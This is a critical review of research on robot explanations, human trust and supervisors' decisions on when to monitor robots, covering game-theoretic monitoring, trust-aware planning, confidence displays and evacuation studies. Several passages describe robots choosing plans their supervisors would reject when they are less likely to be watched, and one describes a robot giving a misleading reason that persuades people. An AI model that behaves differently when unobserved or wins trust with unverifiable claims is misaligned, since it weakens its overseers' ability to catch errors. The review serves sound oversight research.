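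Wang and Abdulaziz's software translates the problem into a network of timed automata, which are simple abstract machines with clocks. An existing tool then searches for a way to reach the goal. If it finds none, it produces a certificate, which another program checks. An error in the translation would make the result worthless, so they proved the translation correct using Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing proofs that a computer can check. Bugs in the search tool would do little harm, because the checker tests its output.

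A supervisor who sees that the checker has accepted a proof knows that the plan is the best one in the robot's model, but may not know why. The supervisor has to trust the checker instead of the planner, which is an improvement because the checker is much smaller and easier to test. *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019) is about explaining why a task is impossible in a way users can understand. Users advise the planner on what the plan should include, and the software explains why no plan can follow that advice. The paper suggests that people may be more comfortable giving advice, such as "go through A", than writing a complete alternative plan.

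### Deciding when to watch the robot

A supervisor can also watch the robot at work. This can reveal false facts as well as bad reasoning, but it uses up the time that an autonomous robot is supposed to save.

Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati (2019), in *To Monitor Or Not*, treat the decision whether to monitor a robot as a game between the robot and its supervisor. The robot must deliver coffee and a parcel. Its cost for planning and travel is 13.54 units if it carries both on one tray and 17.80 if it makes two trips. Some supervisors consider the single tray unsafe because the coffee might spill on the parcel, and the robot doesn't know whether its supervisor is one of them. If such a supervisor sees the single tray and stops the robot, the robot's cost rises to 26.54.

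If this supervisor always watches, the robot makes two trips and the watching seems wasted. If the supervisor never watches, the robot uses one tray. The answer is to watch some of the time, unpredictably. When the supervisor watches with probability $q$, two trips are cheaper for the robot if

$$26.54q + 13.54(1-q) > 17.80,$$

which means that $q$ has to be more than about 0.33, or roughly 20 minutes in every hour.

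The supervisor could instead read the plan before the robot sets off. The robot loses less if it is stopped at that stage, so the supervisor would have to read about 43% of the plans. But the supervisor loses 0.95 units by reading a plan for two trips and 8 by watching the trips, so the average loss is 0.4 units for reading and 2.6 for watching. Reading is adequate only because the model assumes that the robot never lies and never shows one plan and then carries out another.

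Both kinds of monitoring work here by deterrence. A robot that has mistakenly classified corridor A as blocked will choose the same route however often the supervisor watches, so monitoring helps with unintentional errors only if it catches them.

People struggle to find the best amount of monitoring. Sengupta and colleagues had 32 graduate students divide an imaginary hour between monitoring the robot and marking exam papers for pay. On the first of five trials, 5 students came close to the optimum, 18 played it safe by monitoring, and 9 spent too long marking papers. Advice seems to help. *Computational Accounts of Trust in Human AI Interaction* (Zahedi, 2023) reports a later study of 26 students in which those who received a recommended minimum were close to it by the final round, while the others were not.

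Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling the Interplay between Human Trust and Monitoring*, measured how people's choice to monitor a robot depends on their trust in it. In each of ten rounds, 62 students chose between monitoring a simulated robot and labelling images for extra points. Monitoring earned 100 points if the robot succeeded and 50 if the student stopped a failing plan. Labelling earned 200 points if the robot succeeded and lost 200 if it failed. A student who would notice every failure earns more points on average by monitoring when the robot's chance of success is below about 71%.

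After each round, the students rated their trust in the robot on a short questionnaire. Zahedi and colleagues divided the trust scale into four equal ranges and estimated the chance of monitoring in each.

| Trust in the robot | Chance of monitoring |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter of the scale | 67% |
| Second quarter | 63% |
| Third quarter | 57% |
| Highest quarter | 28% |

The overall correlation between trust and monitoring was weak (−0.21) but statistically significant. The robot's task changed with the student's level of trust, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. The exact figures may also be unreliable, because Zahedi's thesis reports 558 observations but its correlation test implies about twice as many.

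A supervisor can sensibly monitor a robot less as their trust in it rises, if that trust is accurate. But if a persuasive explanation has raised trust in an unreliable robot, the supervisor will watch it less and miss the mistakes that would have corrected that trust. *Trust-Aware Planning* (2023) describes a robot that follows efficient but surprising plans when it is monitored less, on the assumption that its model of the task is correct.

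## Experiments in which robots explained their plans

In 2018, Chakraborti and colleagues ran two studies set in a damaged building, with a robot inside and a supervisor outside who had an outdated map. They tested whether people can see that the robot's plan is the best one once their map is corrected, which is necessary for model reconciliation to succeed.

### People in the robot's place

In the first study, 22 people played the robot. Each had to explain 12 routes, using two maps per route. The first map showed the real building and the robot's route, and the second showed the building as a teammate believed it to be. Participants marked corrections on the teammate's map to convince the teammate that the route would work and was the best available. Ten of the 22 also had to use as little information as possible.

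The 12 people without this limit mostly marked every difference between the maps (a model patch). Those who had to be brief mostly marked only the differences that made the route the best one (a minimally complete explanation). Few people in either group stopped at the facts that made the route possible. People therefore seem to care about ruling out the alternatives, as the theory assumes, but they don't shorten an explanation unless asked. They may have had little reason to shorten theirs here because the maps had few differences and there was no time limit.

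The study doesn't show that people would choose to explain a route by correcting a map, because the instructions told participants to do so. Participants agreed more strongly that the corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added written notes. Some compared the route's cost with that of an alternative. Others left out facts that the teammate could learn by watching. For example, if the robot drives through a corridor that is blocked on the teammate's map, the teammate can infer that the corridor is open. Watching the robot also gives the teammate direct evidence, which a report from the robot does not.

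### Judging the robot's routes

In the second study, 27 people played the supervisor in a computer game. On each of 12 maps, they saw the robot's route and had to decide whether it was the best one or merely one that worked. They could ask for an explanation, which consisted of corrections to their map, or skip to the next map.

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Judging the route correctly | +50 |
| Mistaking the best route for a worse one, or the reverse | −20 |
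| Asking for an explanation | −5 |
| Skipping the map | 0 |
| Accepting an impossible route | −400 |

The 400-point penalty was a bluff to discourage guessing, since none of the routes was impossible. Participants received $10 and could earn another $10 by scoring at least 540 points. Someone who asked for an explanation on every map and then judged every route correctly would score exactly 540.

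When the robot used its own best route, the game randomly chose one of three types of explanation. A model patch or a minimally complete explanation always proved that the route was the best. On four or five of the 12 maps (the paper gives both numbers), a plan patch proved only that the route would work, so the correct conclusion was that it worked but might not be the best.

People who asked for an explanation were "overwhelmingly able to identify the correct choice" for all three types of explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues chart the percentages for each type but don't test whether the differences between them are significant. The result is reasonable evidence that people can follow corrections to a small map and notice when the corrections leave the question open, but not that they can tell whether a route is really the best in the building. The study measured whether people drew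 the right conclusion from the corrections, so after an incomplete plan patch, the answer that counted as correct was that the route might not be the best, even though it was.

People asked for an explanation about 60% of the time when the robot's plan looked worse than another on their own map, according to the version of the study that Chakraborti and colleagues published in 2019. They asked about a third of the time when the plan looked like the best. In theory, they should always ask in the first case and never in the second. The 2018 version bases these rates on 447 plans, although 27 people judging 12 plans each would see only 324.

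The scoring explains many of the unnecessary requests. Someone who is right with probability $p$ can expect $70p - 20$ points for judging the route immediately, or 45 points for asking first if the explanation removes all doubt. Asking then gives a higher expected score to anyone less than about 93% sure, even ignoring the possible loss of 400 points.

The missing requests are harder to explain. Chakraborti and colleagues suspect that people couldn't always work out what followed from their map. If so, some participants may not have noticed that the route was surprising, and a robot that waits for questions would not correct these people.

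Participants still asked for explanations of fully explicable plans, even though these had almost three times the plan cost of the robot's own best plans. They asked about compromise plans roughly as often as about the robot's own best plans, because both looked wrong on the participant's map.

### Trust in a robot that never failed

After the game, most participants strongly agreed with the statement "My trust in the robot increased during the study". This doesn't establish that the explanations helped participants judge whether the robot deserved their trust. All the plans would have reached their goal and all the corrections were true, so anything that made people trust the robot more to do its task, even flattery, would have made their trust more accurate. Participants never encountered a robot with a faulty sensor, which could have sent false corrections that looked just as convincing.

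The study can't show that the explanations caused the increase, because it had no group without them. Trust may have risen simply because people had played 12 rounds with a robot that hadn't failed. Participants also rated their trust only at the end, so they had to remember how much they had trusted the robot at the start. If their trust had been growing, they might have asked for fewer explanations as the game went on, but Chakraborti and colleagues found no clear trend. The abstract of the 2018 version presents the study as showing how trust evolves, but the 2019 version drops this claim.

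In *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) had people supervise an unfamiliar robot while working on a task of their own. Some received an explanation of how the robot would behave, and a comparison group did not. The behavioural measure of reliance was how willing people were to get on with their own task while the robot acted alone. In the first few trials, those who had received the explanation left the robot alone more, but the difference faded as both groups gained experience.

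The explanation may have told people what they would otherwise have learned by watching. That would be useful at the start of a mission, as long as the robot was reliable enough to justify depending on it that early. The participants' survey answers did not reflect the changes in their behaviour, which is another reason to be cautious about a single question asked at the end of a study.

### Expected plans when trust is low

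A robot can also gain trust by doing what its supervisor expects, but this often means taking a longer route. The trust-aware planning algorithm by Zahedi and Sreedharan decides when the extra cost is worthwhile. It divides the supervisor's trust into levels, four in their tests, and assumes that the robot knows the current level, for example from a questionnaire. The supervisor watches the robot with probability $\omega_i$ at trust level $i$, and watches less as trust rises. The algorithm assumes that trust changes after each task as follows:

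1. If the robot follows the plan the supervisor expects, trust rises by one level.
2. If it follows a surprising plan and the supervisor isn't watching, the supervisor learns only that the robot reached its goal, and trust also rises by one level.
3. If it follows a surprising plan and the supervisor is watching, trust stays the same or falls by one level. A fall is more likely the more surprising the plan is.

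A supervisor who sees a surprising plan may also stop the robot. If the plan normally costs $C$, and costs $S$ when the supervisor is watching (including a penalty for an unfinished task), its expected cost is

$$(1-\omega_i)\,C + \omega_i\,S.$$

In one task from their experiment, the expected route cost 12 and the lowest-cost route cost 6. If $S$ is 16, the lowest-cost route is better on average when $6(1-\omega_i) + 16\omega_i < 12$, that is, when the supervisor watches less than 60% of the time. Zahedi and Sreedharan estimated from their data that people watch 72%, 64%, 52% and 23% of the time at the four levels, from lowest to highest. The robot would therefore take the expected route at the two lower levels and the lowest-cost route at the two higher levels.

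The full algorithm also considers future tasks, since a supervisor who loses trust will watch the robot more. In most of the settings that Zahedi and Sreedharan tried, the algorithm produced this same policy.

The researchers tested the policy on 79 people, nearly all of them students. In each of ten rounds, participants chose whether to watch the robot or label images for extra points, then answered four questions about trust. One group's robot used the policy. The other groups' robots always followed the expected plan, always followed the most efficient plan, or chose between the two at random.

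By the last round, average trust on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.74 with the algorithm, 0.55 with random choices and 0.39 with the lowest-cost plans. Trust grew fastest in the group that always saw expected plans, but not significantly faster than in the algorithm's group. The total cost of the robot's work and the participant's watching averaged 156 with the algorithm and 3,170 when the robot always did what people expected.

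Most of this saving probably came from one of the four tasks. In the other three, the expected plan's cost was at most about twice that of the lowest-cost plan, but in this one it was 500 instead of 19. The robot received this task only when trust was at its highest level, and about six rounds of it would account for nearly all of the 3,170 saved.

The experiment shows that trust can depend heavily on something other than reliability. Every robot would have reached its goal in every round if the participant had let it, yet average trust in the last round was almost twice as high when the robot used the algorithm as when it followed the optimal plans. It was reasonable for participants to stop the robot, because three of the four optimal plans were impossible on the maps they saw. Plans that people expected reduced undertrust here, but they would presumably also raise trust in a robot that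 often fails.

When a robot's model might be wrong, Zahedi and Sreedharan suggest adding a large penalty for failures that happen while nobody is watching, so that the algorithm won't build complete trust where it isn't warranted.

The trust results also depend on which participants were included in the analysis. Zahedi and Sreedharan excluded anyone who had watched the robot in three rounds or fewer, reasoning that these people had seen too little of its behaviour. This removed about a third of the participants, probably including many of the most trusting.

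None of the robots explained anything. The algorithm counts a plan as expected if the supervisor either expected it from the start or accepted it after an explanation. Zahedi and Sreedharan leave the question of whether both kinds of plan earn the same trust for future work.

### Showing the robot's decisions as it works

In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) compared several ways of explaining a robot's actions. The robot had learned to open medicine bottles, some with safety caps, from 64 human demonstrations recorded with a glove that sensed the position and force of the hand. It combined a symbolic planner with a haptic model. The planner had learned which sequences of actions, such as grasp, push, twist and pull, open a bottle, and the haptic model chose the next action based on the forces on the robot's gripper.

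The experiment had 150 students in five equal groups. Everyone watched one video in which the robot opened a bottle and one in which it failed. Three groups also saw a live display of the planner's decisions, the forces on the gripper, or both. After each video, a fourth group read a short summary of why the robot had succeeded or failed. The fifth group saw only the videos.

The students then rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle. Finally, they watched a new attempt without explanation and predicted each next action from eight options, so random guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time.

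| Shown with the videos | Average trust | Next actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.7 | 48% |
| Text summary | 70.1 | 59% |
| Forces on the gripper | 75.7 | 54% |
| Planner's decisions | 81.9 | 64% |
| Planner's decisions and forces | 82.6 | 64% |

Both displays that included the planner's decisions significantly raised trust and improved predictions, compared with the videos alone. The display of forces alone had no significant effect on either. The text summary improved predictions but not trust.

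The students' predictions are better understood as a measure of their mental model of the robot than as a second measure of trust, which is how Edmonds and colleagues treat them, because the text group understood the robot better without trusting it more. The comparison doesn't show why the displays were more persuasive than the text. The displays gave more detail and appeared while the robot was working, whereas the researchers wrote the text summaries themselves and showed them afterwards.

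Higher trust wasn't necessarily more accurate trust here either. All five groups saw the same robot succeed once and fail once. In separate tests, the robot tried to open each of five bottles 31 times and succeeded less often on bottles with more complicated caps. Edmonds and colleagues could have asked students to estimate the success rate for each bottle and compared the answers with these results. A display that raised trust equally for every bottle would worsen overtrust on the hardest ones.

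The prediction task doesn't fill this gap, because it used a successful attempt. A supervisor can know that the robot will twist the cap after pushing it without knowing whether the cap will come off.

The display that raised trust also didn't always show the component that mattered most to performance. On the bottle with the most complicated cap, the haptic model alone outperformed the planner alone, yet showing people the forces had little effect on their trust. Edmonds and colleagues conclude that the parts of a system that gain people's trust may not be those that make it perform well. They recommend combining both kinds of parts, which could improve performance and trust without making trust more accurate.

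### When the explanation contains the answer

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that, unlike the earlier planning studies, included wrong plans. Thirty people judged two plans from each of four planners for a robot that moves balls between rooms with two grippers. A classical planner was always right. The other three used the language model GPT-4o and were, by design, right half the time. One of these gave only the plan, another added an explanation, and the third let people ask for part of the plan to be rewritten.

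With explanations, people correctly accepted or rejected an average of 88% of plans (1.76 out of 2), compared with 76% (1.52 out of 2) with the language model alone. The difference was significant (p = 0.020). Trust did not change significantly.

The explanations told people whether each plan was right before they judged it. For instance, one said that a plan was wrong because the robot never moved ball 4 from room 4 to room 1. Without explanations, people had to judge the plans before learning whether they were right. Better judgments without inflated trust are what defenders of verifiable explanations hope for, but here they come from comparing judgments made with and without knowing the answer. It is more surprising that people still misjudged 12% of the plans after being told the answer.

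The researchers wrote the explanations knowing which plans were right, but a language model that produces a faulty plan may also produce a faulty explanation of it. A fairer test would give people a fact they could check, such as where ball 4 ends up, and have them judge the plan before telling them whether it succeeds. Some explanations should also be wrong, to show whether people check them or simply believe them.

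The trust ratings are more informative. On a seven-point scale, people rated the classical planner at 5.68 and the language model at 3.97 before learning whether the current plan was right. Afterwards, the ratings were 6.27 and 3.85. People therefore trusted the more reliable planner more, although they may have been judging partly by the result of their first task with each one. Chen and colleagues had predicted that explanations would raise trust in the language model, but they found no significant change. They mention better calibration as one possible reason. Explanations didn't improve the language model's plans, so accurate trust in it should not have risen. However, the absence of a significant change among 30 people is weak support for that reading.

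The pattern was the opposite when people could revise plans. Average accuracy fell from 1.52 to 1.38, and trust after the revision was 4.45, compared with 3.85 for the language model alone. Neither difference was significant, but Chen and colleagues suspect people assumed a revised plan must be better and checked it less carefully.

### Explanations from a robot guide dog

In some settings, people can't look at a map or a plan. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, Young, Lian and colleagues (2026) had a four-legged robot lead 12 people along a hallway with chairs and pedestrians. Two of the participants were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten wore eye masks. As it walked, the robot gave spoken explanations of at most eight words. A language model generated them from the obstacles the robot had detected and, in two of the three conditions,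 its planned path.

People who were more satisfied with the explanations also trusted the robot more, and the correlation was almost perfect (r = 0.949). The correlation doesn't show that better explanations caused the trust. Participants answered both sets of questions after each walk, and some of the trust questions were about how well the robot communicated. A correlation this high may mean that both sets of answers reflected one overall impression of the robot.

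Participants gave the highest ratings to explanations that combined obstacles with the planned path and came every three seconds. Average trust was 3.81 out of 5 in this condition and 3.49 when the robot spoke every two seconds, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants rated their trust only after walks with explanations, so the study can't show whether the explanations raised trust.

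Participants reported trusting the robot more when it did what it had just announced. Even someone who can't see can easily verify this kind of explanation, by feeling whether the robot turns right after announcing that it will. But this only confirms that the robot is following its plan, which may still lead into an obstacle it hasn't detected. The robot's software did not detect walls or support beams, and some participants had minor collisions with them.

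The explanations were also sometimes wrong, such as when the robot announced a turn that didn't exist. Yet both participants who were blind or visually impaired found the robot more trustworthy because it sounded definite, and one of them commented that "it wasn't guessing". Young and colleagues didn't test whether these errors lowered trust, because they compared average ratings between conditions, not between walks with and without a mistake. One participant did report being less satisfied with the explanations after noticing that the robot's words and movements didn't match.

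## Experiments with robots that err or refuse

To find out whether explanations help people decide when to follow a robot, researchers need a robot that is sometimes wrong, so that people have mistakes to catch.

### A scout robot with a faulty camera

Wang and colleagues recruited 220 people online to work with the scout robot described earlier, which advises its teammate whether a building is safe to enter without protective gear. About half of them worked with a robot that was always right. The rest worked with the version with the faulty camera, which was wrong about roughly one building in six, always by calling a dangerous building safe.

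The robot always announced whether it had classified a building as safe. Depending on the group, it also gave the readings from its chemical sensor and camera, the readings from all three sensors, its confidence as a percentage, or no further information. The table shows the results for the faulty robot.

| | No explanation | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
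| Successful missions | 52.2% | 43.0% | 93.7% | 97.0% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| Recommendations followed | 74.2% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 84.6% |
| Trust in the robot's ability (1–7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Self-rated understanding (1–7) | 3.66 | 4.46 | 5.71 | 5.51 |

Two sensor readings were no better than none, except that people felt they understood the robot more. A third reading more than doubled the success rate. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they followed the robot, so the improvement came mainly from following it in the right cases.

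A comparison with blind reliance supports this. Someone who always followed this robot would have decided correctly about 83% of the time. People with no explanation or two sensor readings did worse, while people with three readings or a confidence figure did better. People could only exceed 83% by rejecting wrong recommendations more often than right ones. If everyone faced the same mix of right and wrong recommendations, the averages imply roughly the following rates.

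| | Right recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 78% | 57% |
| Two sensors | 81% | 59% |
| Three sensors | 91% | 34% |
| Confidence figure | 96% | 28% |

People accepted more of the robot's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones, the same pattern as with the checkable explanation in the worked example of a hundred recommendations.

### What the third sensor added

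The obvious explanation is that the microphone let people cross-check the camera. The camera gave the same report, no gunmen, in empty buildings and in buildings where it had missed one. Someone who had learned to distrust it still didn't know which buildings were dangerous, and had to either wear the gear everywhere or take the risk. With the microphone, the robot might report that the camera had seen no gunmen but the microphone had picked up a suspicious conversation. The person could then put on the gear even though the robot had declared the building safe.

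This check is real but limited. The person couldn't hear the conversation and had to believe the robot's report of it. But the microphone did not share the camera's fault, so a mismatch between their data was evidence of a mistake.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because the two-sensor and three-sensor groups were recruited at different times. Wang and colleagues first ran only the no-explanation and two-sensor groups. When the two readings made little difference, they designed the other two explanations and recruited new participants for a second round.

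The wording changed too. In the two-sensor message, people also read whether it would be dangerous to enter without the gear, and that the gear would slow them down a little. Wang and colleagues cut these sentences from the later messages to shorten them. People may have paid more attention to the sensor readings because there was less to read.

Eighteen people did not complete the experiment properly, and all of them were in groups that received explanations. The group sizes suggest that nearly all were in the second round, where they would have made up almost a fifth of the recruits. If they were the least attentive people, their absence would make explanations look more effective than they were. But even if all eighteen had failed every mission, the success rate with the faulty robot in the second round would still have been about 70%, compared with 52% for people who received no explanation.

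The confidence figure is a bigger problem for the cross-checking account, because it worked at least as well as three sensor readings but showed nothing about the sensors. A low figure reflected the same conflict between sensors that the three readings displayed, so people only had to learn what a low number meant.

The results therefore support a broader claim than the one about cross-checking. An explanation helped when it differed between the robot's right and wrong recommendations in a way that people could act on, whether or not they could see why it differed. But both successful explanations depended on the microphone. If a gunman had kept quiet, all three readings would have looked reassuring and the robot would have reported high confidence in a wrong answer.

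### Equal trust in a faulty robot and a perfect one

In a second 2016 paper, Wang and colleagues compared the faulty robot with the perfect one, leaving out the two-sensor groups. The averages for the faulty robot are almost identical in the two papers, so the papers evidently share participants and the second is not a replication of the first.

| | Faulty robot, no explanation | Faulty robot, confidence figure | Perfect robot, no explanation | Perfect robot, confidence figure |
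|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.39 | 6.18 |
| Recommendations followed | 74.2% | 84.6% | 93.4% | 87.8% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 93.4% | 87.8% |

Without explanations, people trusted the perfect robot about two points more than the faulty one, which was wrong in a sixth of the buildings. With confidence figures, the difference almost disappeared. Yet people who saw the faulty robot's confidence figures made far better decisions than people who didn't.

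The confidence figures improved calibration in one sense, by helping people tell right recommendations from wrong ones, but worsened it in the other, because people's trust ratings no longer reflected how reliable each robot was overall. Judged only by people's decisions, the explanation would be called a success, but the trust ratings alone might lead a reader to conclude that it had caused overtrust.

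One possible reason is that people were rating the robot together with its warnings. A robot that often expresses doubt when it is wrong is more useful than one that makes the same mistakes confidently. Wang and colleagues suggest this. They contrast their robot's explanations with the general reason for errors that Dzindolet and colleagues gave people before they used an aid. No participant worked with both robots, so none could compare them.

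Someone could also know exactly which part of the robot is faulty, distrust that part, and still have a high average on the questionnaire. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) lists the 13 statements about ability, and only two concern the camera specifically. Someone who gave those two the lowest mark and the other eleven the highest would average 6.1, almost exactly the average in the three-sensor group. This is a less likely reason for the high trust in the confidence group, because a percentage doesn't show which sensor is faulty.

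A third possibility is that people who did well gave the robot some of the credit. Gurney and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 data and a later experiment in which the robot learned as it went. Within each version of the experiment, everyone received the same sequence of right and wrong recommendations, so differences in success came from people's own choices. Yet people who made more correct decisions rated the robot as more benevolent. Each additional correct decision was associated with a rating about 0.1 points higher on the seven-point scale, after controlling for explanation type and how often the person followed the robot.

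The robot had been no kinder to the successful players. If success can make a robot seem kinder, it may also make the robot seem more capable, although Gurney and colleagues found only weak evidence of that. The high trust in the faulty robot may therefore be partly due to how well the missions went.

### How trust changed from one mistake to the next

In *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues looked at what 105 people did immediately before and after the faulty robot's mistakes became apparent. People who ignored a wrong recommendation and then followed the next right one reported the most trust in the robot. Those who followed both, ignored both, or followed the wrong one and then ignored the right one reported less trust, and these three groups did not differ significantly from each other.

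Trust was also more closely correlated with making correct decisions than with following the robot. Its correlation with correct decisions rose from 0.26 in the first mission to 0.54 in the third, while its correlation with following the robot rose from close to zero to 0.28.

Wang and colleagues conclude that trust may depend less on believing that the robot is right than on understanding when it is right. A simpler interpretation, based on the finding by Gurney and colleagues, is that people like a robot more after doing well with it. Both could be true, but either way, a designer can't assume that someone who ignores a recommendation distrusts the robot, because those who ignored one at the right moment trusted the robot most.

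*Is It My looks?*, by Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, describes a later, larger test of confidence figures with 61 students at a US military college. Participants completed eight missions of 15 buildings each, believing they had a new robot each time. Half of the robots gave confidence figures. Every robot had a faulty camera and was wrong about three of the 15 buildings.

To do well, people had to work out which of the robot's recommendations were wrong. Putting the gear on and taking it off took 40 seconds, so wearing it in every building used up the entire ten-minute limit. Always following the robot led to three injuries, each with a three-minute penalty.

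| | No explanation | Confidence figure |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |
| Trust (1–7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Self-rated understanding (1–7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Named the faulty part correctly | 41.4% | 27.5% |

Wang and colleagues point out that students who saw confidence figures followed the robot about as often as it was right, which was 80% of the time. As the worked example showed, matching rates don't prove that they followed it in the right cases. The number of correct decisions is better evidence of that. Together, the averages for following the robot and for correct decisions imply that students without an explanation followed practically all of the wrong recommendations and about 86% of the right ones. Students with confidence figures followed about 35% of the wrong ones and 90% of the right ones.

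Students also trusted the robot more when it gave confidence figures but followed it less. Without the figures, they distrusted the robot but still followed it into danger, perhaps because they had no better way to choose. A study that measured trust only by compliance would have wrongly concluded that the figures reduced trust.

The confidence figures made students feel that they understood the robot better, but made them worse at identifying which part needed repair. Wang and colleagues suggest that students without explanations had to work out what was wrong from experience, while the others could rely on the number. Relying on the number is enough during a mission, but someone who knows that the camera is faulty can have it repaired and can predict which kinds of danger the robot will miss.

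### Learning what a confidence figure means

People can't tell from a percentage alone how much confidence is enough. *Clustering Behavior to Recognize Subjective Beliefs in Human-Agent Teams* (Pynadath, Wang and colleagues, 2018) follows people's choices in the same military experiment and shows that they had to learn this from the outcomes. In the second mission, for example, the robot reported 63% confidence each time it missed a gunman, 86% when it correctly detected chemicals, and 96% or 97% for the safe buildings.

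A student who followed the robot only when its confidence was above 80% would therefore have made every decision correctly. Eight students did so in that mission. Six seem to have set the limit at 90% and done the opposite of what the robot recommended when its confidence was lower. They wore the gear where the robot had missed a gunman, but walked unprotected into the building where it had correctly warned of chemicals.

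Students who were given confidence figures made all 15 decisions correctly in 108 of about 250 missions. Without the figures, no student did so in a similar number of missions, and the most common strategy was to follow every recommendation. Among students with the figures, the number with perfect missions rose from 9 in the first mission and 8 in the second to between 16 and 19 in each of the last four. The order of the robots was random, so the improvement probably came from learning how to use the figures.

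These students could check the robot's confidence against the outcome, but only after entering the building. The checks were useful because the students always learned whether the robot was right, and because its confidence was distinctly lower when it was wrong. A supervisor who rarely learns the outcome, or whose robot is sometimes 97% confident in a wrong answer, would learn much less from such checks.

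Half of the robots admitted each mistake and promised to update their algorithms after the mission, but this had no significant overall effect on trust or decisions. It may have raised trust slightly, from 2.86 to 3.13, when the robot gave no confidence figures, but the evidence for that difference is borderline. The students never saw the robot again, so they couldn't find out whether it had kept its promise.

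After the first mission, students trusted robots that looked like dogs less than robots that looked like machines (3.58 compared with 4.39). This difference disappeared from the second mission onwards, but the difference between robots with and without confidence figures remained.

In the later experiment that Gurney and colleagues reanalysed, the robot did learn during the mission, which covered 45 buildings. One version gave no explanation, another reported the sensor readings behind its decision, and a third also explained what it had learned from its mistakes. After a mistake, the third version might report that it had updated its model but would still make the same recommendation from the same readings. People could test this the next time those readings appeared.

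People who received the explanation of learning followed the robot more often and made more correct decisions than either of the other groups. Most of the increase came from people accepting advice not to wear the gear. When a robot is usually right, following it more often is enough to produce more correct decisions, so the result doesn't show that people got better at spotting its mistakes.

People's early choices may help a robot decide how much to explain. In *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions*, Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) analysed three of the group's experiments. In all three, whether people followed the robot's first recommendation predicted their compliance better than a standard questionnaire about their disposition to trust. In the 45-building experiment, people who followed the first recommendation followed about 12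 percentage points more of the rest. Higher scores on the questionnaire went with slightly less compliance. But a robot that used these predictions only to win over sceptical people would make their reliance worse whenever they were right to be sceptical.

### Agents that display goals, reasons and forecasts

Researchers working with the US Army have tested more detailed explanations. The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model divides what an agent can display into three levels. The first covers its goals and planned actions, the second its reasoning, and the third the outcomes it expects and how uncertain they are.

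*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested such displays with people directing a group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a plan and a backup. Its first choice was wrong in three of eight missions because of information such as the commander's intent. Performance and trust increased as the display showed more, but workload did not.

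In this case, people could check the recommendation against what they knew about the commander's priorities. If an agent displays that it chose a plan for its speed, an operator who knows that the commander cares more about secrecy can see why the plan is wrong. Displaying the reasons wouldn't have helped as much if the agent's mistake had come from a false sensor reading that the operator couldn't see. The increase in trust is harder to interpret because the agent was equally accurate at every level of the display, so higher trust did not necessarily match the agent's accuracy better.

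Later work by the same research community addresses calibration more explicitly. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) describes tests of two interfaces, one for infantry working with a ground robot and one for managing a team of robotic vehicles. Team performance rose with transparency, and participants calibrated their trust in the agent more appropriately. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two studies with similar benefits. Trust also rose with transparency, but adding information about uncertainty did not increase it further.

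That seems to conflict with the scout robot, where confidence figures raised trust considerably, but the comparisons were different. The scout robot's figures replaced a bare recommendation, while these displays already included goals and reasons before the researchers added uncertainty. Information about uncertainty gives people reasons both to accept and to reject advice, so it can be useful without raising average trust.

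### Following a robot out of a building

In a 2016 experiment at Georgia Tech, Robinette, Li and colleagues had a robot guide people to a room in an office building, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. When the robot pointed the way out, all 26 participants followed its directions, although half of them had watched it navigate badly minutes earlier.

The robot gave no reasons, but people could have checked its directions against the door they had come in by. In a further test, the robot pointed towards a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had entered. Having a check available was not enough to make people use it. They may have suspected that the fire wasn't real, or assumed that anyone who put a rescue robot in the building had made sure it worked. Wagner, who worked on the experiment, still concludes in *Understanding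 Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (2024) that people tend to overtrust robots in evacuations.

People are much less willing to follow a robot when a crowd is going the other way. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues built a simulated office in which a robot first led participants to a meeting room by an obviously roundabout route. When an emergency began, the robot pointed to an exit on the right while computer-controlled characters ran to the left. About 60 people saw each message.

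| Robot's message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Asks the person to follow | 22% |
| "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

Only the last two messages produced significantly more followers than no message. The empty reason ("because I am a robot") did little better than asking people to follow, so the experiment provides little support for the idea that any reason is enough to persuade people. The group that received no message came from an earlier experiment, so comparisons with it are less reliable than comparisons among the other four groups.

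The most persuasive reason was misleading, because the robot's exit and the crowd's were the same distance away. Participants couldn't see this when they chose, but they had seen the robot take a bad route through the same building, which was a reason to doubt that it knew the closest exit. Even so, nearly four times as many followed it as when it gave no message.

The experiment shows that a claim people can't check can lead many of them to whichever exit the robot indicates. It doesn't establish that the explanation made their decisions worse, because neither exit was safer. In a real fire, the outcome would depend on whether the robot was right.

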